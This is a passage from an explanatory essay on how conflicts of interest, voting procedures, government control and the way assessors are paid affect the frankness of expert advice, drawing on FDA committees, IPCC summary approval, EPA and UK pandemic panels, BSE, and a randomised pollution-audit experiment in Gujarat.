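But other evidence on that rise is mixed. Newham and Midjord, whose study of voting order appears below, found that an average of 66% of votes per question were yes before mid-2007 and 61% afterwards, without adjusting for the mix of drugs. The committees' voting procedure also changed in the same year as the law, so it is hard to isolate the effect of either.

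It is also unclear how many experts a committee would have to give up. The trade publication The Gray Sheet's *FDA Proposes Changes To Advisory Committee Voting Procedures* links to a report of a study that concluded conflict-free committees would be expensive to assemble and would probably exclude many of the best-qualified people. But Lurie and colleagues pointed out that 7 of the 16 committees they examined already kept the share of conflicted appearances at or below 20%.

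### Why the studies disagree

A smaller study, *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021), examined 476 votes by the committee on stomach and bowel drugs between 1998 and 2018. It found no link between industry ties and votes, but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect.

| Study | Meetings | Ties to the drug's maker | Other ties |
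|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 76, from 2001–04 | Relative risk 0.74, not significant | Competitor: relative risk 1.20, significant |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 172, from 2001–08 | Relative risk 0.85, not significant | Competitor: relative risk 1.13, significant only in the simulation |
| Pham-Kanter | 379, from 1997–2011 | Maker only: odds ratio 1.49, significant | Maker and competitors: odds ratio 1.16, not significant |
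| Khan and colleagues | 34, from 1998–2018 | Odds ratio 1.18, not significant | Competitor: odds ratio 0.94, not significant |

Khan's margin of error for ties to the maker runs from 0.56 to 2.39. That range includes both no effect and Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49, so the study is consistent with either.

The gap between Pham-Kanter's results and the contractor's is harder to dismiss. If 60% of members without ties vote yes, Pham-Kanter's odds ratios of 1.49 for members tied only to the maker and 1.16 for those tied to several firms correspond to relative risks of about 1.15 and 1.06. A group that includes both kinds of member should fall in between, but the contractor's margin of error for ties to the maker reaches only 1.10. The two studies are therefore just about compatible if most of the contractor's conflicted members had ties to several firms.

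The FDA's screening also hides part of the effect. Members with the largest stakes in the maker never vote, so every study measures only the influence of ties that the FDA judged tolerable. Those ties have become rarer. On the committee Khan studied, they affected about a third of votes until 2005 and about a tenth or fewer after that.

The contractor's method, taken from Lurie and colleagues, also counts every financial tie equally, though there is little reason to expect a small speaking fee and a long consultancy to have the same influence. Owning shares may matter less than people assume. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies concerned, so a member could expect to gain little from a slanted vote. Advisory board seats,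 which create a personal relationship, show the largest effect.

The evidence suggests that most industry ties make little difference to advisers' votes, but that a close and exclusive tie to the drug's maker affects them substantially. Most of the support for the second finding comes from one study.

### Company money outside the voting membership

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies covering meetings from 1997 to 2022. The evidence on members' votes was mixed, but members of the public who spoke at the meetings were consistently more likely to support the drug if they had financial ties, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1.

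Anyone may speak at these sessions, and the FDA encourages but does not require speakers to disclose their interests. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a company had paid for a speaker's travel. A company can benefit without changing anyone's mind by paying the fares of patients who already like the drug. Speakers tend to favour approval anyway. HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval* reports that 82% of speakers in one study supported approval, as did 99% of patients and relatives with experience of the drug.

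Most committee meetings include a patient representative and a consumer representative. They rarely take money from companies directly, but some of the advocacy groups they are active in do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that received drug company money that year. At 11% of meetings, the donor was the maker of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

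The FDA's handling of conflicts is also hard for outsiders to check. For *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, examined 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between 2018 and 2025. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings, which led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorisations for members whose connections might only look like conflicts. It publishes the waivers but not the authorisations, of which it granted 123 across all its committees between the 2018 and 2024 financial years.

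In 2019 the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it decides what counts as a financial conflict. By March 2026 it had not published a replacement, more than 13 years after Congress required one. The health department accepted the auditors' recommendation to set a timetable. Without the guidance, the public cannot tell whether a low number of waivers means members have fewer ties or the FDA has changed what it counts as a conflict.

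### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until 2007, committee members voted aloud in seating order. At the 1999 meeting on Vioxx, the member the chair called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Later voters were in the position of the second forecaster in Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, who hears the first forecast and ignores contrary evidence of their own.

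Since 30 July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They then state their votes for the record and can explain them. According to *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010), the FDA's official reason for the change was that early voters might influence later ones, and critics also suspected that such conformity helped drug companies.

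Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from sequential to simultaneous voting to estimate how much panelists had copied earlier votes. In their data, which cover 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014, 48% of questions ended in unanimous votes under the old system, compared with 29% under the new one. Clear evidence can also produce unanimous votes, so they built a model in which each member has a private impression of the drug and some members also take earlier votes into account. They used the simultaneous votes to estimate how much members agree without copying. Any extra agreement in the sequential votes, especially in their exact order, points to herding.

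By one estimate, about half of members were willing to be swayed by earlier votes, but those earlier votes changed only about 9% of votes under the old system of sequential voting. The rest of the time, earlier votes agreed with the member's own view or were not strong enough to override it. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular members (55% against 38%), and members with conflict-of-interest waivers were more prone than those without. Given these estimates, simultaneous voting gives a committee a better chance of reaching the right answer.

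Chan and Markou think the discussion before the vote mattered more than copying during it. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016 and finds a similar fall in unanimous votes, from about 45% to 26%. After the change, members also discussed a wider range of topics, shared speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to each other. Chan and Markou reason that members who will no longer hear their colleagues' votes have to find out their views beforehand. When they adjusted for the breadth of discussion, the direct effect of the voting rule more than halved and was no longer significant.

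That adjustment isn't conclusive, because a difficult drug will produce both a broad discussion and a split vote. The conflict-of-interest rules also tightened at about the same time, and the Vioxx affair may have made everyone more careful.

Chan and Markou also report that drugs recommended under the new system were less likely to be withdrawn from the market later or given a new boxed warning, the FDA's strongest. Committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so this was not simply a result of rejecting more. Their measure does not cover mistaken rejections of drugs that would have helped people.

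*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration* found that members of heart device panels who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even where votes were simultaneous. This is the opposite of what herding predicts, but the study left out unanimous meetings, where herding would be strongest.

The FDA never seriously considered secret voting. Urfalino and Costa explain that if the danger is a company's influence over an expert, a public vote lets everyone see who may have given in to it. The Fed's transcripts showed that publicity made members less willing to disagree. The FDA's present system reduces that effect somewhat, because members commit to a vote before they know who agrees with them.

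By 2024 some people were questioning whether committees should vote. Lurie, who by then had worked for the FDA and moved to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, argued in testimony that they should keep voting (CSPI 2024). He also called the effect of conflicts in the 2006 study "small". A vote at least gives outsiders a plain answer to compare with what the agency does next.

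### What companies said about rejection letters

Committee meetings are public, but for decades the FDA kept its rejections confidential. When it decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the reasons. Investors, doctors and patients learned only what the company chose to announce.

While Lurie was at the FDA, he and others there had access to these letters and could compare them with the companies' press releases. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) split 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 statements and checked which of them appeared in the press releases.

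The press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. For 11 letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 13 the press release contained none of the letter's points. Thirty-two letters requested a new clinical trial to show safety or effectiveness, and companies mentioned the request in 19 cases. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

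This is a clean comparison, though counting statements exaggerates the gap a little, since nobody expects a press release to list every manufacturing query. Leaving out deaths and trial requests is much harder to excuse. The agency was judging the companies' honesty about its own letters, but anyone with the letters could have checked the matching, because it was a comparison of texts.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters, mostly for drugs that it had later approved. That September it released 89 more and said it would publish new letters soon after sending them. A company can still issue a vague press release, but readers can now compare it with the FDA's letter.

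Publication may also change the letters. Staff wrote the 61 letters in the study expecting only the company to read them. An official who knows that investors will read a letter the same week may check the facts more carefully or word criticism more cautiously. Comparing letters from before and after September 2025 would show which happened.

### Fees and deadlines

The FDA itself depends on drug companies for money. Since 1992, companies have paid fees when they apply for approval, and in return the agency has promised to finish most reviews by set deadlines. It negotiates those targets with the industry every five years, and Congress then renews the law that authorizes the fees. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi 2022, *BMJ*) reported that fees covered 65% of the FDA's budget for drugs, 86% of the British regulator's, 89% of the European Medicines Agency's and 96% of the Australian regulator's.

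A company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the agency does not earn more by approving it. Any influence is more likely to come through the review deadlines and the negotiations over them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons (odds ratio 5.5). Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

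FDA staff disputed the data, but later work found a similar pattern. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had safety problems after approval at 1.9 times the rate of the others.

The agency can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it, but a reviewer with doubts and no time left has to choose between approving the drug and defending a refusal. Reviews that run up to the deadline may also have had difficult evidence from the start, in which case the drugs would have had more problems under any timetable.

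Faster reviews also have benefits that a count of safety problems leaves out. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs under the fees saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost no more than 56,000. These estimates support paying for enough reviewers, but taxpayers could fund them instead. Because Congress introduced the fees and the deadlines together, nobody has been able to show whether the same reviewers, working to the same deadlines on public money, would have reached different verdicts.

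## Do scientific committees speak more plainly when government has less control over them?

In a few cases, the same or very similar experts have reported on the same evidence under different degrees of government control. The best documented case is in climate science, where governments approve every line of a report's summary but leave its chapters to the scientists.

### The climate summary and its chapters

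The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses published research on climate change. Outside scientists write its reports over several years and respond to every reviewer's comment. Governments then accept the report as a whole, but they approve its short "summary for policymakers" sentence by sentence, with the scientists in the room. Approval needs consensus, so a single country can hold it up.

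In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on ways of cutting emissions. One section assessed how well international climate agreements work. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter behind it, published his letter of complaint to the organisers as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (2014). Many of the delegates who reviewed the section were themselves climate negotiators, so governments were both sponsoring the assessment and being assessed. A small group of these delegates had two hours late on the Friday night to agree on a text. They deleted almost 75% of the section, including nearly all the explanations and examples, and sometimes dropped a sentence because one or two countries objected.

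Stavins was defending his own draft, but an independent word count mostly supports him. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, found that the section shrank from 677 words to 233, a cut of 66%. Their figure probably differs from his because they started from an earlier draft.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, records the changes elsewhere in the summary in its *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

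| Scientists' draft | What governments approved | Who objected to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions rose faster in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end | China, Canada, Saudi Arabia, India |
| Burning fossil fuels caused 80% of the growth in emissions in 2000–2010 | Fossil fuels and industrial processes caused about 78% of the growth in 1970–2010, and a similar share in 2000–2010 | Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Egypt and others |
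| More than half of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, dates from the last 40 years | "About half", with no tonnages | China |
| Higher temperatures than those listed cannot be ruled out | Nothing | China |
| Charts and text on emissions by countries' income group | Nothing | A number of developing countries |

Most of the reworded sentences became less forceful but lost little information. The approved summary still gave the average annual growth in emissions as 1.3% for 1970–2000 and 2.2% for 2000–2010, so a careful reader could see that growth had sped up. The new sentence on fossil fuels is arguably more informative than the old one because it covers both periods.

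Deleting the income groups was a real loss. The scientists had sorted countries into four groups by income because it was the most important factor they assessed behind a country's emissions. Opponents replied that grouping by income alone left out history, and that diplomats would carry the groups into negotiations on a new climate treaty. After three days without agreement, the session removed the charts and the related text. It also removed two references to the chapters containing the data, after China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected to them.

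Berlin was an extreme case. Mach and colleagues studied eight summaries from two rounds of IPCC reports, and all eight grew by 17% to 53% between the draft that governments reviewed and the final version. Some sensitive passages grew the most. A passage on the apparent pause in global warming, which the press had already picked up, went from 54 words to 128. In the summary on climate impacts, the scientists made 598 of the 886 changes before the governments met, mostly for clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288, made in the meeting, had more to do with policy relevance and emphasis.

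A longer text is not necessarily franker, since the extra words can be qualifications. Christopher Field, one of the four, had also co-chaired the working group on impacts, so the team was close to its subject. But their count shows that the same approval rule can produce very different results. Governments approved and lengthened a box on dangerous climate change in the impacts summary, then deleted a similar box from the summary of the whole round of reports.

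### Why scientists accept governments' edits

Governments also influence the text before they meet, through written comments on the draft. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) traced 3,646 such comments on the 2022 summary about cutting emissions. The scientists changed the text in response to 31% of them and deleted something in response to 8%. They were more likely to accept a comment from the government of a country where some of the section's authors worked.

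Crippa and Bayer treat the scientists' draft as the objective standard, so they count accepted comments as political influence. This overstates political influence, because some comments simply improve the text. In one of their examples, the United States asked why solar and wind power had similar capacity but different shares of electricity output, and the scientists added an explanation.

Authors' preference for their home governments' comments is harder to explain as good editing. Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments pressure the scientists directly, because authors who worked for ministries and other non-research employers did not show this preference. They think academics have career reasons to stay on good terms with a government that influences appointments and research funding. In a survey of 225 IPCC authors, two thirds said that the reports affect national research strategies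 and funding. But the authors showed no favouritism when they judged comments whose nationality varied at random, so the career explanation remains a hypothesis. Crippa and Bayer suggest that the experiment found no favouritism because it made each person individually responsible for a decision that real teams share.

Supporters of approval argue that it makes governments accept the findings. Once delegates have agreed on a sentence, other governments generally expect them not to dispute it in treaty negotiations, according to *Governmental Approval*, a chapter in an academic book on the IPCC. It quotes two former IPCC leaders, Field and Vicente Barros, as saying that the sessions "generate broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge". Approval also gives a voice to countries that supply few of the scientists. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India together provided almost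 four in ten of the 2022 report's authors.

The three co-chairs of the Berlin session made a narrower defence in *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), their reply to Stavins. They wrote that the scientists had also agreed to the approved text and that the chapters had not changed. One co-chair, Ottmar Edenhofer, later rejected the charge that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. According to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement from his institute in Potsdam, he argued that the IPCC must find a way to get assessments of climate policy through approval or risk becoming less relevant.

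Nobody has measured how much approval changes what governments later do, so the size of this benefit is unknown. The drawback is easier to see, because people who read only the summary miss what governments deleted from it. The deleted material is still in the chapters, but the full report that Stavins worked on ran to more than 2,000 pages and its summary to 33. Hughes, a political scientist at Aberystwyth University who has studied the approval sessions, calls the summary the most widely read and influential part of the IPCC's work.

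### The air pollution panel that met after its dismissal

Governments edited the words of the IPCC's scientists but left them in their posts, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed which scientists advised it. The EPA sets limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can pass from the lungs into the blood. The law requires it to consult the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. A larger panel of specialists traditionally helped the committee, because seven people cannot cover all the relevant fields. Samet, a physician who once chaired the committee, told Congress that the draft scientific review of particles alone ran to almost 1,900 pages.

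In October 2018 the EPA disbanded its specialist panel on particle pollution. A year later, at least 20 of its 26 former members reconvened without pay as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. They followed the official procedures and rules on open meetings, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, where one of them worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group critical of the administration, hosted the meeting.

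The panel concluded that the existing limits did not protect public health. The annual limit was 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and the panel's chair, Chris Frey, said the panel was likely to recommend between 8 and 10 (Reilly, 2019, *Indy Science Panel Touts Tougher Soot Standards, Hopes Courts Will Help*). The panel's letter went to the official committee, whose members could not agree on whether the evidence called the annual limit into question. In December 2020 the EPA left the limits unchanged (*Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter*, 2020).

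The dismissed scientists were clearly blunter than the official committee, for several possible reasons. They had more relevant expertise. The official committee had no epidemiologist, and in April 2019 it had asked the EPA to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. The independent panel's host also wanted tighter limits, and its members may have wanted to prove that the EPA had been wrong to dismiss them. In the small model, the two groups may have differed mainly in what they believed (t) rather than in how much pressure they felt (k), since a government that chooses the experts doesn't need to press them.

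Later events somewhat favour the independent panel's conclusion. The new administration replaced the official committee after the 2020 election. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the new members agreed unanimously that the limit of 12 was inadequate, with a majority favouring 8 to 10 and a minority 10 to 11. But their chair, Lianne Sheppard, had sat on the disbanded panel, so the new committee was not a fresh check on that panel. The EPA set the limit at 9 in 2024. Under President Trump, it then asked a federal court to strike down the rule, and the court unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

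### Two British committees on one pandemic

When Covid-19 reached Britain, the government took advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Its joint chairs were the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. At first the government published neither the names of SAGE's members nor its minutes. Newspapers then revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had attended its meetings. On 4 May 2020 a former chief scientific adviser, David King, launched a rival called Independent SAGE. Its scientists appointed themselves, broadcast their meetings and addressed their advice to the public.

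The two groups differed in plainness partly because they had different jobs. SAGE mostly described the state of the epidemic, gave levels of confidence for its findings and set out the likely effects of various measures. It left the choice of policy to ministers. Independent SAGE told the government what to do, and in July 2020, for example, it called for a strategy of eliminating the virus from the country.

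SAGE could still be blunt in private. On 21 September 2020 its members listed a short national lockdown among the measures to consider at once, and warned that failing to act would have "catastrophic consequences". The public did not see the minutes of that meeting until 12 October, a few hours after the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had announced a milder system of local restrictions. Independent SAGE called for a short lockdown that month too, and England went into one on 5 November. In this case, SAGE's members did not control when the public could read their advice, so a right to publish would have mattered more to candour than any further protection for their jobs.

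Independent SAGE was quicker to state its views in public, but it was not reliably more accurate. In May 2020 it argued that reopening English schools on 1 June was too early, and no surge followed the partial reopening. In July 2021 several of its members signed a letter in *The Lancet* warning against lifting England's remaining restrictions. Recorded cases fell for about two weeks after the restrictions ended on 19 July, then rose again in August. Official advisers made mistakes too. Neil Ferguson, who sat on the government's modelling group, said in July that 100,000 cases a day were almost inevitable, but Britain did not reach that level until December. In December 2021 official modellers produced scenarios for the omicron variant with between 600 and 6,000 deaths a day in England if the government added no restrictions. It added none, and deaths stayed below 400 a day.

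These examples are too few to rank the two groups, and the scientists who joined Independent SAGE already thought the government was doing too little. The examples do show that official advisers could be too gloomy as well as too reassuring. Several SAGE participants criticised the government in the press and kept their places, unlike the drugs adviser David Nutt, whom the home secretary dismissed in 2009.

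The public inquiry into the pandemic was more critical of the advice ministers received before 2020. In its first report, in July 2024, it found that advisers had too little freedom to express differing views and that groupthink often weakened their advice. This resembles the pull towards consensus in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory.

### How advisers came to reassure the public about beef

Independent SAGE's founders could point to an earlier British failure. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. In 1988 the government asked a working party of senior scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger. None worked for a ministry, but the group had no specialist in this family of diseases. The agriculture ministry, which helped set up the working party, was responsible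 for both food safety and the prosperity of farmers.

Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this judgement was wrong. An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that ministers and officials had repeatedly cited the first conclusion as if it were settled science and lost sight of the warning. Officials sincerely believed the risk was remote, and the inquiry did not find that the government had lied. Officials were so worried about an irrational scare that they ran what the inquiry called a campaign of reassurance.

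The advisers had also softened some of their own findings. The working party was worried enough about medicines made from cattle tissue to alert the licensing authorities, but its published report called that risk remote too, partly because its members feared a vaccine scare. It recommended keeping cattle offal out of baby food but not out of other food. In their history of the affair, Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone quote a member who later explained that a general ban on cattle brains had seemed a "no-goer" because the ministry already found the group's proposals radical. Nobody had told the scientists to drop the idea, so this was self-censorship.

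The next committee, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, concluded in July 1990 that there was no scientific justification for avoiding British beef. The government had already banned the riskiest offal from human food, so the advice depended partly on slaughterhouses obeying the ban, and many did not fully obey it. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

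The advisers' main error was honest, since hardly anything was known about whether the disease could infect people. Greater independence would not have supplied the missing evidence, but it might have affected the recommendations that the group thought the ministry would reject. An adviser who could speak directly to the public could also have repeated the warning that ministers left out. In 2000 the government moved responsibility for food safety to a new arm's-length body, the Food Standards Agency, which was to put consumers first and publish its advice.

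### Whether open procedures make panels more guarded

Some experienced advisers think that publishing more, the usual remedy for failures like these, has made panels less useful. Frederick Anderson, an American lawyer, argued this in "Improving Scientific Advice to Government", a 2003 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He discussed panels at the National Academy of Sciences, an independent society that advises the government, and the Science Advisory Board, which the EPA appoints. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, both adopted more formal procedures, including longer financial questionnaires, public comment on proposed members and more open meetings.

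Anderson thinks these rules have made meetings resemble public hearings before neutral judges. Good scientists decline to serve because of the paperwork and the exposure. Those who serve face lobbying and are less free to drop a position they have taken in public. Conveners choose people without opinions over the most knowledgeable candidates. He fears this weakens the advice, and he recommends fewer public sessions and more confidential discussion.

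His evidence comes from serving on Academy panels for 30 years and from other participants, who recognised the pattern when he tried out his ideas on them. He calls his views "impressionistic" and notes that nobody had collected data. Some later evidence partly supports him. New members of the Federal Reserve's committee challenged the chair less after the Fed agreed to publish its transcripts, and the FDA's drug committees lost expertise when Congress limited waivers for members with conflicts of interest.

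Another of Anderson's recommendations would make advice less candid. He wants reports without dissenting views, because he thinks dissent detracts from them and may give interest groups a last chance to grandstand. Private discussion followed by a unanimous report would hide disagreement that readers need to know about. The 2019 split in the official air pollution committee, for instance, showed the public that some members did not think the limit was safe, even though the EPA had chosen them.

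### American advisory committees since 2025

Anderson complained that the rules for federal advisory panels had become too strict. The rules come from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires panels to be fairly balanced and, in most cases, to meet in public. Since 2025 the Trump administration has closed many of the panels and, in some cases, worked around the rules.

*Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis that Scientific American republished in April 2026, found that the administration had ended more than 100 advisory committees to science agencies. The health department closed 77 in 2025, over a quarter of its total, compared with two in the 2024 financial year. NASA closed six of its 11. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts 150 closures at science agencies in 2025 alone, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), a Michigan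 Public radio report.

The White House said the committees that were shut down "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but did not explain individual decisions. The stated aim of the February 2025 executive order behind the closures was to cut waste. Some former officials accept that a few committees were no longer useful. But cost does not explain the overall pattern well, because most members were volunteers and the administration also made the remaining committees less open.

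The health department held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous decade. The FDA, its drug regulator, cut its committees' meeting days from 41 to 15, according to Public Citizen. Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip Defying Agency Advice* that Congress created more than 580 of the government's advisory boards, which agencies often cannot abolish on their own, but that some boards have stopped meeting or have no members left. Formally protecting a committee from abolition therefore does little if its sponsor can decline to call a meeting.

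Fewer meetings give outsiders fewer chances to disagree with an agency on the record. They also make it harder to tell whether the remaining advice is less frank, which the drop in meetings alone does not prove. Juan Meza, a mathematician who served on several of these committees, recalls one that advised the Department of Energy against a supercomputer investment its leaders wanted. The department reluctantly followed the advice. Meza says the committee's independence gave members the leeway to say no.

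The same department later took the opposite approach. In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers who doubted the scientific consensus on climate change to review the subject. The department did not announce the group, which met in private. The group's report disputed the finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Emails released in a lawsuit showed that the department's own reviewers had called parts of the draft "misleading" before publication, and in January 2026 a court ruled against the department for bypassing the 1972 law. The five researchers may have believed everything they wrote, but Wright had chosen them to say it, so the bluntness of their report is not evidence of candour.

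The most consequential change was to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines for Americans. Doctors follow its schedule, and insurers use it to decide what to cover. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He said conflicts of interest had made the committee a "rubber stamp" for the drug industry. Scientists and medical organisations replied that some of his appointees had a record of promoting doubts about vaccines, as Kennedy had himself.

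Within six months the new members had reversed or weakened several recommendations:

- In June 2025 they voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a preservative that vaccine critics had long blamed for harm and that earlier reviews had found safe.
- In September they replaced the general recommendation of Covid-19 vaccines with individual decisions, and advised against the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in children under four, who would get separate injections.
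- In December they voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. Mothers who test negative for the virus would decide with a doctor whether their baby got it, and babies who did not would wait at least two months for a first dose.

Kennedy justified the change as making the committee more independent of the vaccine makers, whose products it assessed. But it also made the committee much more dependent on its sponsor, because one minister with known views had chosen every member at once. A committee whose members leave at different times cannot change its mind so abruptly unless the evidence changes. Here, the evidence on the hepatitis B vaccine had not changed much between the old committee's last meeting and the new committee's vote, but the membership had changed completely.

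In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Kennedy's appointments, ruling that they probably violated the requirement for a fair balance of expertise and viewpoints. The health department then rewrote the committee's charter to broaden its scope and focus it on vaccine risks. Meanwhile, scientists have set up unofficial committees on vaccines, autism and the census, as the air pollution panel did in 2019. These committees can publish what they like, but agencies don't have to give them data or respond to them.

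## Does it matter who pays and who picks the assessor?

When governments change how independent their advisers are, they usually change the advisers as well. The American vaccine committee got new members and a closer tie to the health secretary at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. Research on auditors and rating agencies can better isolate the effect of independence, because sometimes the same firm works under two sets of rules, and in one case a lottery decided which rules applied. In these markets the pressure comes mostly from the assessed party, which hires the assessor and can hire a more obliging one next year.

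### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states, and three of the country's five most polluted rivers run through it. Its Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that government inspections were not working. As a second check, it required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent the results to the plant and the board.

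The formal rules gave the auditors good reasons to be honest. The board recertified each team every two years and could strike off anyone who filed a false report. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running.

The prices suggested that many of the measurements never took place. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some reports cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). Taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000.

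### A lottery for auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random half of the plants kept the old system. The other half moved to a new one with four parts:

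- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

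Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare an auditor's reading with an independent one of the same pollutant, at the same outlet, in both halves of the experiment.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat readings placed only 19% there. They also reported some very clean plants as dirtier than they were. Auditors who only wanted to please clients would have had no reason to do this, so the most likely explanation is that many wrote down a safe number instead of measuring anything.

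| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks (all pollutants) | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors (all pollutants) | 85% | 67% |
| Excess of auditors' figure over the repeat checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

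The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still bunched too many particle readings just below the limit.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. This rules out an explanation that most of the evidence so far leaves open, that independent assessors are different people with different views.

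About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board taking its strongest measures mainly against extreme polluters. It rarely threatened closure or cut off power when a plant was slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit.

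The effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on reporting. It came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

### Why the trial cannot show which part worked

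Every plant in the new system got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. A variation on the earlier model shows why this matters. Let c be the weight an auditor puts on avoiding a false reading, which was fixed at 1 before, and m the weight on pleasing the plant. The reported figure is then

r = (ct + ma) / (c + m)

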